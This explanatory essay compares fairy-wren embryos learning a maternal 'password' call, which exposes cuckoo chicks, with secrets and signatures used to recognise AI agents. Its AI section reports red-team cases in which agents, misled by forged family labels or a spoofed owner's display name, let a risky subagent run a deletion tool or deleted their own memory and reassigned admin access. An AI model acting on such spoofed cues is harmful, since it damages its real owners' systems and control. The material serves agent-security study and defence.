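# Learned passwords in animals and secrets stored in AI model weights

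## What a recognition secret is

A recognition secret is information that distinguishes the members of a group, who have it, from outsiders, who don't. A sentry who asks for a password relies on one. Some birds appear to rely on one too, and engineers now want something similar for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks largely on their own.

The superb fairy-wren is a small songbird of south-eastern Australia. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo is a brood parasite, which means it lays its eggs in the nests of another species, the host, and leaves the host to raise its young. A fairy-wren returning to the nest with an insect therefore has to decide whether to feed the chick begging there. Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic learning of vocal passwords in superb fairy-wrens reveals intruder cuckoo nestlings*, found that females call to their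 eggs, that the hatched chicks beg with elements of that call, and that adults respond less to the begging of cuckoos and of other wrens' chicks. They called the learned element a password. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) pointed out in *Fairy Wren Passwords* that the password comes too late to save the wren's own chicks, because the young cuckoo throws them out of the nest. It does let the parents stop feeding the cuckoo and start a new brood.

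An AI agent makes a similar decision when it hands work to other agents. In a common arrangement, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among several subagents and chooses which of them may change files or run programs. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 test tasks in which one of four subagents had a risky goal. In some tasks they changed the label that told the orchestrator which model family a subagent came from. In one run with reversed labels, a user asked for more disk space, and the available cleaning tool had a script that deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator let a subagent falsely labeled as a member of its own family run the tool, and gave the subagent that really was from its family only the script to inspect. Across the tests, swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response.

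A verifier decides whether another party is a member, based on evidence of the secret. An impostor is an outsider that tries to pass as a member. The parent bird and the orchestrator are both verifiers, and a server can be one too. The fairy-wren has evidence that a stranger may be unable to provide, while the orchestrator had a label that anyone could have written.

### Weights, copies and instances

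A language model's weights are numbers, set by training and stored in a file, that determine how the model responds. A copy of the file contains exactly the same numbers, whereas a chick that learns a note by ear produces only something close to the original. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can transfer in about 19 minutes. Unlike stealing a door key, copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

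People can duplicate a checkpoint, a saved file of a model's weights, as often as they like, and no cryptographic mark distinguishes one copy from another. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this among the reasons why methods for recognising people fail with AI agents. Each copy also contains whatever training has put into the weights, including any secret.

One file can also run as many copies at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own conversation, memory and permissions. One instance may have authority to pay a company's invoices while another, started from the same file, answers questions from the public. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish the identity of the model from the identity of the running process, and note that a single agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) makes the same distinction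 and proposes giving each instance a unique string, because a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model, does not identify any particular instance.

### Visible traits

The weakest way to recognise a member is by a trait that anyone can imitate, such as a family label or an agent card. Agent cards are short files that tell other agents an agent's name and skills. An operator writes its own card, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that no third party vouches for the model behind it. A publisher can sign the card, but the signature shows only who published it and that nobody has altered it since.

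*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents on a chat server. One researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner, "Chris". In their existing channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match the owner's and refused to comply. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

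Cuckoos and other brood parasites also copy visible traits, mimicking the eggs of their hosts and the skin colour of the nestlings, as *Host response to cuckoo song is predicted by the future risk* describes. Calls can be copied too. According to *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, newly hatched Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos beg much as fairy-wren chicks do. When researchers moved some to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the young cuckoos changed the pitch range and length of their calls until they closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. A note that differs from nest to nest should be harder to match, because cuckoos cannot evolve the right one in advance, though a chick that can adjust its call might still learn it.

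A verifier may do better to ignore a trait of this sort if it is the only evidence available. Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the identity labels from the orchestrator helped most consistently.

### Passwords

A password is a recognition secret that the member shows to the verifier, who must already know it or, as websites do, hold something to check it against. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published by the US standards agency, require the verifier to store a salted hash. To make one, the verifier combines the password with a random value and applies a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When the user sends the password, the verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results.

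A password is vulnerable when it is shown, because a member sends the same one every time and anyone who records it can send it again. This is called a replay attack, and NIST does not count passwords as resistant to it. Many of the access tokens that agents carry have the same weakness, because whoever captures one can use it. The begging call has it too, since a chick broadcasts its password to everything within earshot. The playback experiments of Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues were in effect successful replay attacks, since adult wrens responded to recordings of chicks from their own nest.

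### Signatures on a fresh challenge

Digital signatures let a member prove that it has a secret without revealing it. Signing requires a secret number called the private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching number called the public key. An AI agent's private key can be held by a custodian, which is a person, service or device outside the model that signs on the agent's behalf and never releases the key.

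Suppose a company's agent needs to change an order on a supplier's server, and the supplier has the agent's public key on file.

1. The agent contacts the server, gives its name and asks to change the order.
2. The server picks a random number that it has not used before and sends it as a challenge.
3. The custodian signs the challenge with the private key, and the agent returns the signature.
4. The server uses the public key to check that the signature fits the number it has just sent, and accepts or refuses.

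In an example with small numbers, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign a challenge, the custodian raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. To check the signature, the server raises it to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. If the challenge is 5, then 5⁷ is 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14, so the signature is 14. The server computes 14³, which is 2,744 and leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the challenge, so the server lets the agent in.

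An eavesdropper who recorded this exchange tries to get in the next day, when the server sends 8. The eavesdropper replays 14, but the server gets 5 from it again instead of 8 and rejects it. The right answer was 2, since 2³ is 8, but computing it from the challenge requires the private key. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error. Real keys of this type, called RSA keys, use numbers of about 600 digits or more, and the signer first condenses the message with a hash function.

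The challenge protects against replay, which a signature alone does not, as NIST's *Glossary* notes. If the custodian always signed the sentence "I am agent 17", anyone who recorded the signature could reuse it indefinitely, like a password. So the challenge must not repeat. NIST asks for at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values. If an eavesdropper had recorded a million exchanges, the chance that the next random challenge matched one of them would be about one in 18 trillion.

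Systems for agents already work in a similar way. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, which lets a website check the signature on an agent's request against a registered public key. Otsuka and colleagues discuss a draft internet standard in which the agent signs the address, the time and a one-time number with every request, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) goes further and bases an agent's identity mainly on such keys, because an attacker without the private key cannot produce a signature that passes the check.

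A live relay can still defeat a fresh challenge. A false server passes the real server's challenge to the agent, collects the signature and sends it back within a second. To prevent this, the signature must cover more than the challenge. NIST recognises two methods, which tie the signature either to the particular connection or to the name of the server the agent connected to. The real server can then reject a signature that the false server obtained.

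### What the verifier holds

With a shared password, the verifier also holds the secret, or at least sees it at every use. Hashing protects the stored list, but a dishonest verifier can still copy the password when it is entered and use it elsewhere. A fresh challenge does not remove the problem if both sides use the same key to answer it. Six-digit codes from a phone app work this way, and NIST warns that the verifier also holds the keys that generate them and must guard them against disclosure. A public key needs protection only against tampering, because a thief who copies the supplier's whole list of public keys cannot sign anything with them.

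The difference between passwords and signatures grows with the size of the group. If fifty agents share one password, any of them can pose as any other, and a leak from one exposes all fifty. Giving every pair its own password limits the damage but takes 1,225 passwords. With signatures, fifty private keys are enough, and no agent needs to hold another's.

### Four questions for any scheme

A scheme has to deliver the secret to members and to nobody else, and the delivery is often the weak point. For example, a cuckoo's egg in a wren's nest is within earshot of the same call as the wren's own eggs. An AI model can acquire a secret in training, and a custodian can generate a key on a device that nobody else has touched.

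An impostor can try to get the secret in several ways. Guessing is the crudest, and a verifier can limit the number of attempts: NIST allows at most 100 wrong attempts in a row, which gives someone guessing a fixed six-digit code one chance in 10,000. Overhearing the secret, copying a file and breaking into a device require different skills and leave different traces. Sometimes the impostor doesn't need to get the secret and can instead persuade its rightful holder to use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe hostile text that steers agents with valid credentials into acting against the wrong target.

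Recognition secrets also differ in what they identify, which may be a family, a model or one instance. The wren's note identifies a nest but doesn't distinguish between the chicks in it, which may be enough for a parent bringing food. A bank that has authorised one instance to make payments needs a secret specific to that instance, because a proof that fits every copy of the model would let them all in. A key identifies whatever its custodian uses it to identify. Even then, a valid signature does not show that a language model is taking part, because an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* points out.

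Revoking a secret or key means declaring it invalid, for example after a leak, so that verifiers stop accepting it. NIST requires verifiers to force a password change when there is evidence of compromise, and requires providers of physical login devices to have a way to disable one as soon as its owner reports it lost. Both rules assume that the verifier can trust the report. Shapira and colleagues tested such a report. A researcher posing as Andy, the owner of two agents, emailed them to warn that a thief had taken over Andy's chat account. The agents asked that account whether it was still Andy, received a yes, and considered the matter closed. They were right to reject the email, which was a trick, but a thief in control of the account would also have said yes. A revocation notice therefore needs its own proof, sent through a channel that the thief does not control.

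## How fairy-wrens teach their embryos a begging call

A female superb fairy-wren incubates her eggs alone. Around the tenth day she starts calling to them from inside the nest, when no other bird is in sight, and she usually stops on the day they hatch. Scientific American reported in 2012 that a team led by Sonia Kleindorfer of Flinders University in Adelaide had discovered by accident that the embryos learn from these calls.

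### From the mother's call to the chick's

The incubation call is a string of short notes, which biologists call elements. Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, sorted them by their shape on a spectrogram, a plot of pitch against time. The A element is a single stroke that falls from high to low in less than a tenth of a second. The B element lasts at least a tenth of a second, and its pitch rises and falls like a wave before a final drop. B's exact shape appears to differ consistently between females, and the chicks' begging resembles it, so researchers also call it the signature element.

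A call lasts about 1.2 seconds on average, but its elements vary a good deal between females. One call that Kleindorfer and colleagues transcribed has five B elements and one A, while another has 19 elements, 14 of them A. This variation probably explains why Discover's *Fairy wrens teach secret passwords to their unborn chicks* described a two-second call with 19 elements, while the later papers describe a shorter one.

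The embryos hear these calls for the last few days before they hatch. Afterwards, the chicks in one nest share a begging call that differs from the calls in other nests. The father and any helpers (other adults attached to the nest) also bring food, so they need to know the note too. The female teaches it to them as well, apparently in a song she sings away from the nest, though press accounts differ on how her mate learns it.

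It is less clear why the call contains A elements, since the chicks do not beg with them. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that the A elements keep the embryos from getting used to B and ignoring it. They also mention an unpublished observation that a mother arriving with food gives a call resembling her A element, and the chicks answer with their version of B. The embryos may therefore be learning both a prompt and its reply, although nobody has tested this.

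### Why cuckoos hear less

A cuckoo embryo has less time to hear the calls because it hatches sooner. According to *Forging a New Link*, a summary of the 2012 paper on vocal passwords, cuckoos hatch after 12 days of incubation and wrens after 15. If the female starts calling on day 10, her own embryos have five days to learn the note and the cuckoo has two. Later papers from the same group report that wrens hatch on day 14, which leaves them about four days.

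The 2012 paper proposed that two days might not be long enough for cuckoo embryos to learn the call. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. Science News' *Birds have clever solution for a cuckoo conundrum* noted in 2014 that scientists were unsure why cuckoos fail to learn. One difficulty is that females differ widely in how often they call, with averages for different years and sites ranging from about 10 to 23 calls an hour. If those rates held all day, a cuckoo embryo that spent two days in a noisy nest would hear about 15% more calls than a wren embryo that spent four days in a quiet one. Some cuckoos should then copy the note better than some wrens.

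*Females that experience threat are better teachers* (2014) reports that wren chicks matched their mother's note more closely where she had called more often, but cuckoo chicks did not. Cuckoo embryos may need more days of exposure rather than more calls, or they may be unable to learn a call in the egg at all. Starting to play wren calls to cuckoo eggs earlier in incubation would help distinguish these explanations.

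A cuckoo could also give its young more exposure to the calls by laying later. An egg laid three days into the wrens' incubation would hatch on the same day as theirs and hear every call they heard. But the young cuckoo would then lose its head start over the wren chicks, and early hatching is thought to be one of a brood parasite's main advantages.

### The egg swap

Chicks might sound like their mothers because they inherit the shape of the note. To test this, Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues recorded 15 nests continuously and cross-fostered eggs, moving them from one female's nest to another's during incubation. A chick from a moved egg has one female's genes but has heard another's calls. Its note should match its genetic mother's if chicks inherit the note, and its foster mother's if they learn it.

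The chicks' calls were most similar to those of their foster mothers, less similar to those of their genetic mothers, and least similar to those of cuckoo chicks. This is still the best evidence that superb fairy-wrens learn the note.

The intermediate result for genetic mothers may partly reflect inheritance. All superb fairy-wrens may be born with a rough version of the note, which each brood adjusts to what it hears. Any chick would then sound somewhat like any female of its species, including its genetic mother. Small inherited differences between families would produce the same ranking. Comparing each moved chick with its genetic mother and with an unrelated female it had never heard would distinguish between these explanations.

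Press reports differ on whether the experiment involved 22 eggs or 22 nests. Eggs in one clutch all hear the same foster mother, so 22 eggs from a few nests would be weaker evidence than results from 22 nests.

It is also unclear when the chicks learn the call. Female superb fairy-wrens stop giving the incubation call at hatching, so their chicks have little chance to copy it afterwards. But the chicks could still adjust their begging by trial and error and keep whichever version brings the most food. The young cuckoos that changed their calls in thornbill nests show that a nestling can adjust its begging after it hatches. In its later studies, the group recorded chicks three to six days after hatching, which leaves time for such adjustment. Recordings from the first hours after hatching would be better evidence of when the chicks learn.

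The note also affected how much food the chicks received. In playback experiments by Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues, adults fed the nestlings less when the calls played were from other nests.

### What embryos respond to

Embryos can learn a note only if they can hear it and distinguish it from others. The researchers tested this by measuring the embryos' heart rates, because a drop in heart rate is a sign of attention in bird and human embryos. Their digital monitor shines light on the egg and detects the pulse from changes in how much light the blood absorbs.

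In the first of these studies, in 2014, the team played minute-long recordings to 43 eggs that were nine to 13 days old, IFLScience reported. Some eggs heard the incubation calls of superb fairy-wrens, some heard another species, and some heard white noise. The embryos' heart rates fell more for their own species than for the other one. The team also played one female's calls repeatedly until the response faded (habituation), then switched to a new female. The embryos' heart rates dropped again, so they could tell one caller from another. National Geographic (2014) compared this with human fetuses, which reach the same stage 32 to 34 weeks after conception.

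These results show that embryos notice and remember sounds, but not that they will later reproduce them. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) reports the same habituation test on 138 embryos of five species, including the little penguin and the Japanese quail, which are not thought to learn their calls by imitation. Embryos of both these species also habituated, although the quail had not fully done so by the end of the test, so habituation in fairy-wren embryos is weak evidence that they copy what they hear.

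In a separate test with 109 embryos, the same paper did find that fairy-wrens and Darwin's finches, which do learn their songs, reacted more strongly to their own species' calls than penguins and quail did. They also reacted to the calls of other species, while the penguins and quail did not. But those calls all came from songbirds, which penguins may have no reason to attend to.

Some evidence suggests that hearing in the egg matters later. Kleindorfer, Evans and colleagues, in *Could prenatal sound discrimination predict vocal complexity later in life?*, measured how well superb fairy-wren embryos told callers apart, in both natural and cross-fostered nests. The embryos that were best at telling callers apart had larger repertoires of sounds after they left the nest. This is a correlation, and healthier embryos might do better on both measures.

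Kleindorfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether embryos pay special attention to the B element. In a 2014 experiment, 13 superb fairy-wren embryos heard a call made of five B elements and 14 heard one made of five A elements. Heart rates fell more in the B group, and a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. The calls came from recordings two years old, so the embryos were probably responding to the type of note rather than to their own mother's version of it. B is longer and more varied than A, which might make it more noticeable to any listener.

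A second experiment, in 2022, gave less support. Sixteen embryos each heard six calls, ranging from all B to all A. If B holds an embryo's attention better, the response should have weakened as A elements replaced B elements. The researchers saw a slight tendency in that direction when they counted only whether the heart rate fell, but neither analysis found a statistically significant effect.

### More calls, closer copies and more predators

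If embryos learn by listening, those that hear more calls should copy them better. *Females that experience threat are better teachers* reports this pattern in superb fairy-wrens. Its dataset, *Incubation calls and playback data of female superb fairy-wrens* (Evans, Colombelli-Negrel and Kleindorfer, 2014), covers 17 nests. At each nest, the researchers recorded the female for two hours on day 10 or 11 of incubation and the chicks for two hours at four to six days old.

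The researchers also played the song of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo near nests, and the females responded by calling to their eggs more often. This fits the idea that the call teaches a password, since a female that hears a cuckoo has more reason to make sure her chicks can identify themselves. It does not prove that extra calls make the chicks copy the call more closely, because the females still determined how often they called. Females in good condition may both call more and lay eggs that develop better. Playing extra calls to only some of the eggs would be a more direct test.

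Kleindorfer, Hoi and colleagues (2014), in *The cost of teaching embryos in superb fairy-wrens*, found that predation is a reason females do not call as often as they can, even if more calling is better for the chicks. Predators took the eggs from nine of 42 natural nests during incubation. The females at those nests had called 18.3 times an hour on average, compared with 11.4 at the nests that survived.

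Some other feature of those nests might have attracted the predators, so the team also set out 100 artificial nests, each with one quail egg and a speaker. Half of the speakers stayed silent, and the others played incubation calls for five hours each morning for three days.

| Calls per hour | Nests | Nests that predators raided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| 15 | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 30 | 30 | 20 (67%) |

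The timing of the raids supports the link with sound. At the nests with 30 calls an hour, 18 of the 20 raids happened while the speaker was playing, whereas none of the four raids at the silent nests happened during the same hours. Plant cover around the nests did not differ between the groups.

The 67% figure probably overstates the danger to a real female, since 30 calls an hour is more than the average in any year of the study. The figure for 15 calls an hour, which is closer to normal behaviour, is still five times the figure for silent nests. No nests played a different sound, so the experiment does not show whether predators recognise the incubation call or investigate any regular noise.

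Passing on the secret is itself risky for the fairy-wren, because each call that gives the embryos another chance to learn the note also reveals the eggs' location to predators. Kleindorfer and colleagues suggest that a female could reduce the risk by calling less often and putting more B elements into each call.

### Other species of fairy-wren

The red-backed fairy-wren is a close relative of the superb fairy-wren. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers recorded 67 of its nests in Queensland, and every female called to her eggs, on average eight to ten times an hour. They also recorded the chicks at 36 of the nests, and the chicks' begging call resembled their mother's B element more than chance would predict on most measures.

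The team then tested whether the resemblance brings food. At nine nests without cuckoos, an observer hid ten metres away and played five seconds of begging calls whenever an adult arrived. The recordings came from chicks of the same age in other nests, and some happened to match the resident female's B element more closely than others. When the match was closer, the female fed a chick on more of her visits, but above a certain level of similarity, a closer match made no difference. Females may therefore sort calls into those that are similar enough and those that are not, as a verifier with a fixed threshold would. Nine nests is a small sample for establishing the shape of this relationship, and each nest heard only one level of similarity.

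The case for learning in the egg is weaker in this species. About 60% of the females kept calling until the chicks were five or six days old, so their chicks could have learned the note in the nest. Chicks made closer copies if their mothers had called more before hatching. Calling after hatching showed no such relationship, but that comparison had only 20 nests. The researchers did not swap any eggs, so the chicks could also have inherited the note.

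Kleindorfer and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 to eight species, seven fairy-wrens and a related grasswren. They recorded 125 females between 2007 and 2020, and all of them produced a B element, although about 4% of the calls analysed lacked it. This result is partly due to definition, because the researchers identified each species' B element by its resemblance to the begging call and generally counted a call as an in-nest call only if it contained one. How closely individual broods matched their own mothers is more informative.

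Kleindorfer and colleagues compared recordings of mothers and their chicks at 86 nests. A computer slid the spectrogram of the mother's B element across that of a chick's begging call and took the highest correlation as the similarity score, from 0 to 1. Chicks' begging calls tended to be more similar to the B element when their mother called more slowly. For each standard deviation increase in the number of elements she produced per second, the score was lower by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People also speak more slowly to infants, and the researchers suggest that a slower call may likewise be easier to learn.

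The effect is modest, since the speed of the call accounts for about 9% of the variation in the scores. Broods also seemed to make closer copies when their mothers used fewer notes before the first B element, but this result depended largely on two nests with very low scores, 0.24 and 0.28. When the researchers replaced these scores with a less extreme value, this relationship was no longer statistically reliable, while the one with speed hardly changed.

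In earlier work on the superb fairy-wren, and to some extent the red-backed, females that called more often had chicks that copied their calls more closely. In the eight-species study, however, the number of calls did not improve predictions of how closely chicks copied once the model included speed and introductory notes. Pooling species with very different habits may hide an effect of call rate within a species, or the earlier correlations may have been partly luck.

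Kleindorfer and colleagues acknowledge that genes could explain the main result, if females that inherit a slow call also pass on an aptitude for imitation. They call for more cross-fostering to rule this out. *Prenatal acoustic communication triggers adaptive vascular programming in the developing avian brain* describes a recent zebra finch experiment with a stricter design. The researchers collected eggs on the day they were laid, put them in incubators and randomly divided each clutch between two sets of recordings, which they played for nine hours a day from day 10 to day 13. Siblings therefore heard different sounds, and no parent was present to influence them in other ways.

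That experiment was about heat calls, which adult zebra finches make in hot weather. Buehler (2026), in *Songs prep the brains of finches yet to hatch*, reported that hearing these calls prepares the brains of unhatched chicks for the heat. This finding adds to the evidence that sound can affect a bird's development before it hatches, but the finches were not learning a note to repeat. A similar experiment in fairy-wrens, with sibling embryos hearing the B elements of different females, would show directly whether embryos copy what they hear.

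### Whether this is teaching

Researchers say the female teaches her embryos, but their definition of teaching doesn't require her to intend them to learn. Under the definition in Kleindorfer and colleagues' 2014 paper on predation, an animal teaches if it changes its behaviour in the presence of a pupil, if it is worse off for doing so or at least gains nothing immediately, and if the pupil acquires a skill or information that benefits the pupil.

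The superb fairy-wren meets these conditions reasonably well. The female calls more as the embryos develop, her calls attract predators, and chicks with the right note get more food. The extra food counts towards teaching only if the chicks get the note from her calls, so the argument depends heavily on the egg swap. Nobody has ruled out inheritance in the other species, so it is too early to call their behaviour teaching. The 2024 paper is therefore more cautious than the earlier ones and says only that the mothers' behaviour is consistent with calls directed at pupils.

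Even the superb fairy-wren teaches only in a limited sense. There is no evidence that a female adjusts her calls to how well her embryos are learning, the way a human teacher can slow down or repeat a lesson when a pupil struggles. She also calls to cuckoo eggs, not just her own.

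## How well the learned call exposes cuckoo chicks

Some hosts of the common cuckoo are very good at spotting a foreign egg in their clutch. If they miss it, they go on feeding a chick that looks nothing like their own young and grows far bigger than its hosts. Lotem (1993), in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts*, argued that such hosts are better off not learning to recognise chicks. Superb fairy-wrens also face cuckoos that get rid of the host's young, yet they abandon some cuckoo chicks, so they must have a way around the problem Lotem identified.

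### The risk of learning from the wrong chick

A bird can safely learn what its eggs look like from its first clutch. Even if a cuckoo has laid there, most of the eggs are the bird's own, so the worst likely outcome is that it also learns to accept the cuckoo's egg. Learning to recognize chicks this way is riskier because a young cuckoo soon has the nest to itself. If a female's first nest contains a cuckoo, it is the only chick she sees. If she takes it as the model for her own young, a mistake biologists call misimprinting, she will reject her real chicks every time she breeds afterwards.

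An example with invented numbers shows how the gains and losses from learning compare. Suppose cuckoos parasitise 20% of nests and every female learns from her first brood. Out of 100 females, 80 learn to recognise their own chicks and 20 learn to recognise the cuckoo. When they breed again, 16 of the 80 find a cuckoo, abandon it and start a new nest. Of the 20 misimprinted females, 16 hatch their own chicks and abandon them. If an undisturbed brood produces three fledglings and a late replacement nest produces one on average, the first group of 16 gains 16 fledglings in total and the second loses 48.

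The two groups are the same size however common cuckoos are. If a fraction p of nests contains a cuckoo, learning changes a female's average output by p(1 − p)(b − c) for each later brood, where b is her gain from abandoning a cuckoo and c is her loss from abandoning her own chicks. Whether learning raises her output therefore depends only on whether b exceeds c. A replacement nest started late in the season is worth less than a brood that has already hatched, so c is larger and learning never raises her output.

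Lotem's model also explains why some hosts do discriminate between chicks. Most of these hosts have parasites that grow up alongside their own young, so a parent sees its own chicks even in a parasitised nest.

*Ejecting chick cheats*, a commentary on hosts that throw cuckoo chicks out of the nest, points out that the argument applies only to recognition that a parent learns from its chicks, not to inborn recognition. It adds that first-year breeders of many host species already reject parasites, which they could not do if they had to learn from a brood first. It also notes that biologists believed for decades that hosts accept all foreign chicks, although few had studied the question thoroughly.

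The password is another way for a female fairy-wren to avoid learning the wrong standard from a cuckoo in her first nest, because she produces the note herself before any chick hatches. The cuckoo's begging does not change the note she gives her next clutch. She may still misjudge a brood that has copied the note badly, but one nest with a cuckoo does not make her reject her own young for life.

The learned call exposes cuckoo chicks only if parents compare begging calls with the mother's note, and not with the begging they have become used to. The evidence for this is inconclusive. In *Vocal imitation of mother's calls by begging Red-backed Fairywren nestlings* (Colombelli-Négrel, Webster and colleagues, 2016), the females that responded to a recording that matched more closely also had live chicks in the nest. Those chicks were probably begging with a similar note, so the females could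 have been comparing the recording with the chicks' calls. Colombelli-Négrel also observed that parents fed normally when recorded cuckoo calls resembled the calls of the chicks in the nest.

If parents learn the standard from their chicks, a lone cuckoo could teach them the wrong one, and Lotem's problem would return. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by swapping whole broods soon after hatching. Chicks that had learned one female's note would then beg from another, and researchers could use playback to test whether she still preferred her own note.

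### How often parents abandon cuckoos

The main figures for superb fairy-wrens predate the discovery of the password. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003) found that the wrens abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. They abandoned every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens as hosts only occasionally, and never deserted their own broods.

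So the wrens did not abandon most of the Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks, a poor result against their main parasite. Rejection also comes late, after about two weeks of incubation. Langmore and Kilner (2010), in *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens*, describe chick rejection as the line of defence that involves the greatest loss for the host. In their view, the wrens depend on it because this cuckoo can usually get past the earlier defences, which would lose them less.

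The password alone does not easily explain the difference between the two cuckoos. Neither should know the mother's note, so a parent that checked only for the note would abandon both equally often. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo probably does better because it is a specialist and has evolved a closer general resemblance to fairy-wren chicks. Some of that resemblance may be visual. Langmore, Stevens and colleagues note in *Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* that theory predicts cuckoo chicks will evolve to look like the host's young once hosts start to reject them.

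Results for red-backed fairy-wrens are similarly mixed. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues report that adults abandoned Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks at six of 13 nests (46%) near Brisbane and at none of six near Cairns. The samples are small, and if abandonment were equally likely at both sites, all six cases would still occur near Brisbane about 6% of the time.

The difference does fit the local risk, however, because rejecting chicks is less useful where cuckoos are rare. Cuckoos parasitised between 1% and 9% of nests a year at Brisbane, but no more than 3% at Cairns.

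None of these figures shows how many parents left because of the call. The rejection rates count abandoned nests. The playback experiments measured how much adults fed their chicks over a short period, and a parent that brings less food for half an hour may not have decided to abandon the nest. The 2012 password study could do little to answer this question because the researchers found very few cuckoos, according to National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*.

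### Lone chicks, experience and adult cuckoos

*Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* (Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues, 2009) offers another explanation of why fairy-wrens abandon a chick, one that doesn't involve the password. The study combined 20 years of observations with two experiments, one that moved young between nests and one that reduced brood size. It found that the decision depends on whether the chick is alone, whether the female has bred before, and whether there are adult cuckoos in the area.

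A lone chick suggests a cuckoo because a young Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo always ends up alone, while wrens usually raise several chicks together. A parent can check for this just by looking into the nest. The cue is unreliable, though, because a wren brood can shrink to a single chick, and the females sometimes abandoned a lone chick of their own species.

Those lone wren chicks had presumably learned their mother's note like any others. If so, the right note does not guarantee that a chick will be fed. Parents also have a reason to abandon a lone chick whether or not they recognize it, because they lose less by starting again than they would with three chicks.

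Experienced females were relatively more likely than first-time breeders to abandon a lone cuckoo and to keep a lone wren. They must have become better at telling the two apart, because a general increase in caution would have made them abandon more of both. Langmore and colleagues suggest that females refine their idea of what a chick should be like as they gain experience.

This result is the hardest one for the password account to explain. A first-time breeder already has her own note, so she should be able to check a chick as well as an older female can. The result still fits the password account if she has the note but does not yet know how much her chicks' copies will vary. After one or two broods, she would be better at telling a poor copy from a stranger's call. It is equally possible that experienced females use something else they have learned, such as how the chick looks or behaves.

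The third factor, the risk from adult cuckoos, changes how much evidence a female needs before she abandons a chick. As this risk increased, the wrens became more likely to abandon single chicks. Seeing an adult cuckoo makes it more likely that a doubtful chick is a cuckoo, though it doesn't show whether any particular chick is one.

The 2009 account mostly complements the password account. Langmore and colleagues concluded that females combine learned recognition cues with outside information, and the begging call could be one of those cues. The two accounts disagree only about how much the call contributes. To measure that, researchers would need to record the chick's begging call at many parasitised nests and test whether parents were quickest to abandon the chicks whose calls matched the password worst, after accounting for the female's experience and the number of cuckoos nearby.

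### Matching the species and matching the brood

Cuckoos have responded to rejection by sounding more like their hosts. Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, found that Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos start with a wren-like call even if they hatch in a thornbill nest. *Breeding site and host selection by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos, Chalcites basalis* reports that at one site near Canberra, the cuckoos laid more than 99% of their eggs in superb fairy-wren nests although other suitable hosts were available, so a wren-like call is a good one to start with there.

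The cuckoos that came to sound like thornbills could not have copied thornbill chicks, because a young cuckoo has the nest to itself. Their begging first became more variable and then settled on the new form. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* explains this as learning by reward. The chick varies its call, the parents bring more food for versions that sound like thornbills, and the chick repeats those versions.

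Budgerigars have shown the same kind of learning in the laboratory. Experimenters gave them food whenever a call came closer to a target that the birds had never heard, and the calls moved towards it. The birds learned faster when the experimenters also played the target. A cuckoo can therefore get closer to the password without overhearing it, if its foster parents feed it more when its call is nearly right.

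Not every cuckoo can match its host's calls, and Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo matches only some of its hosts. It fails to match scarlet robins, whose calls cover a wide range of pitches, and when they raise it, it begs much as it does with other hosts. *Host-Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* offers two explanations: the cuckoo may be unable to make the sound, or the robins may feed it however it sounds, giving it no reason to change.

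The little bronze-cuckoo has a fixed call, as far as anyone can tell. Noh, Gloag and colleagues studied it in the nests of its main host, the large-billed gerygone, in *Imperfect mimicry of host begging calls by a brood parasitic cuckoo*. A cuckoo chick's begging call was most similar to that of the host's chicks just after hatching, when gerygones usually reject cuckoos, and became less similar as the cuckoo grew. A good match seems to matter most in the first days, before the parents have decided whether to reject the chick.

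All these studies compared one species with another. The password is more specific than that, because a cuckoo that sounds like a typical fairy-wren still lacks the note of the brood it has replaced. In the 2012 playbacks, superb fairy-wrens treated the calls of other wrens' chicks no better than cuckoo calls, so a general resemblance to fairy-wrens did not help the caller.

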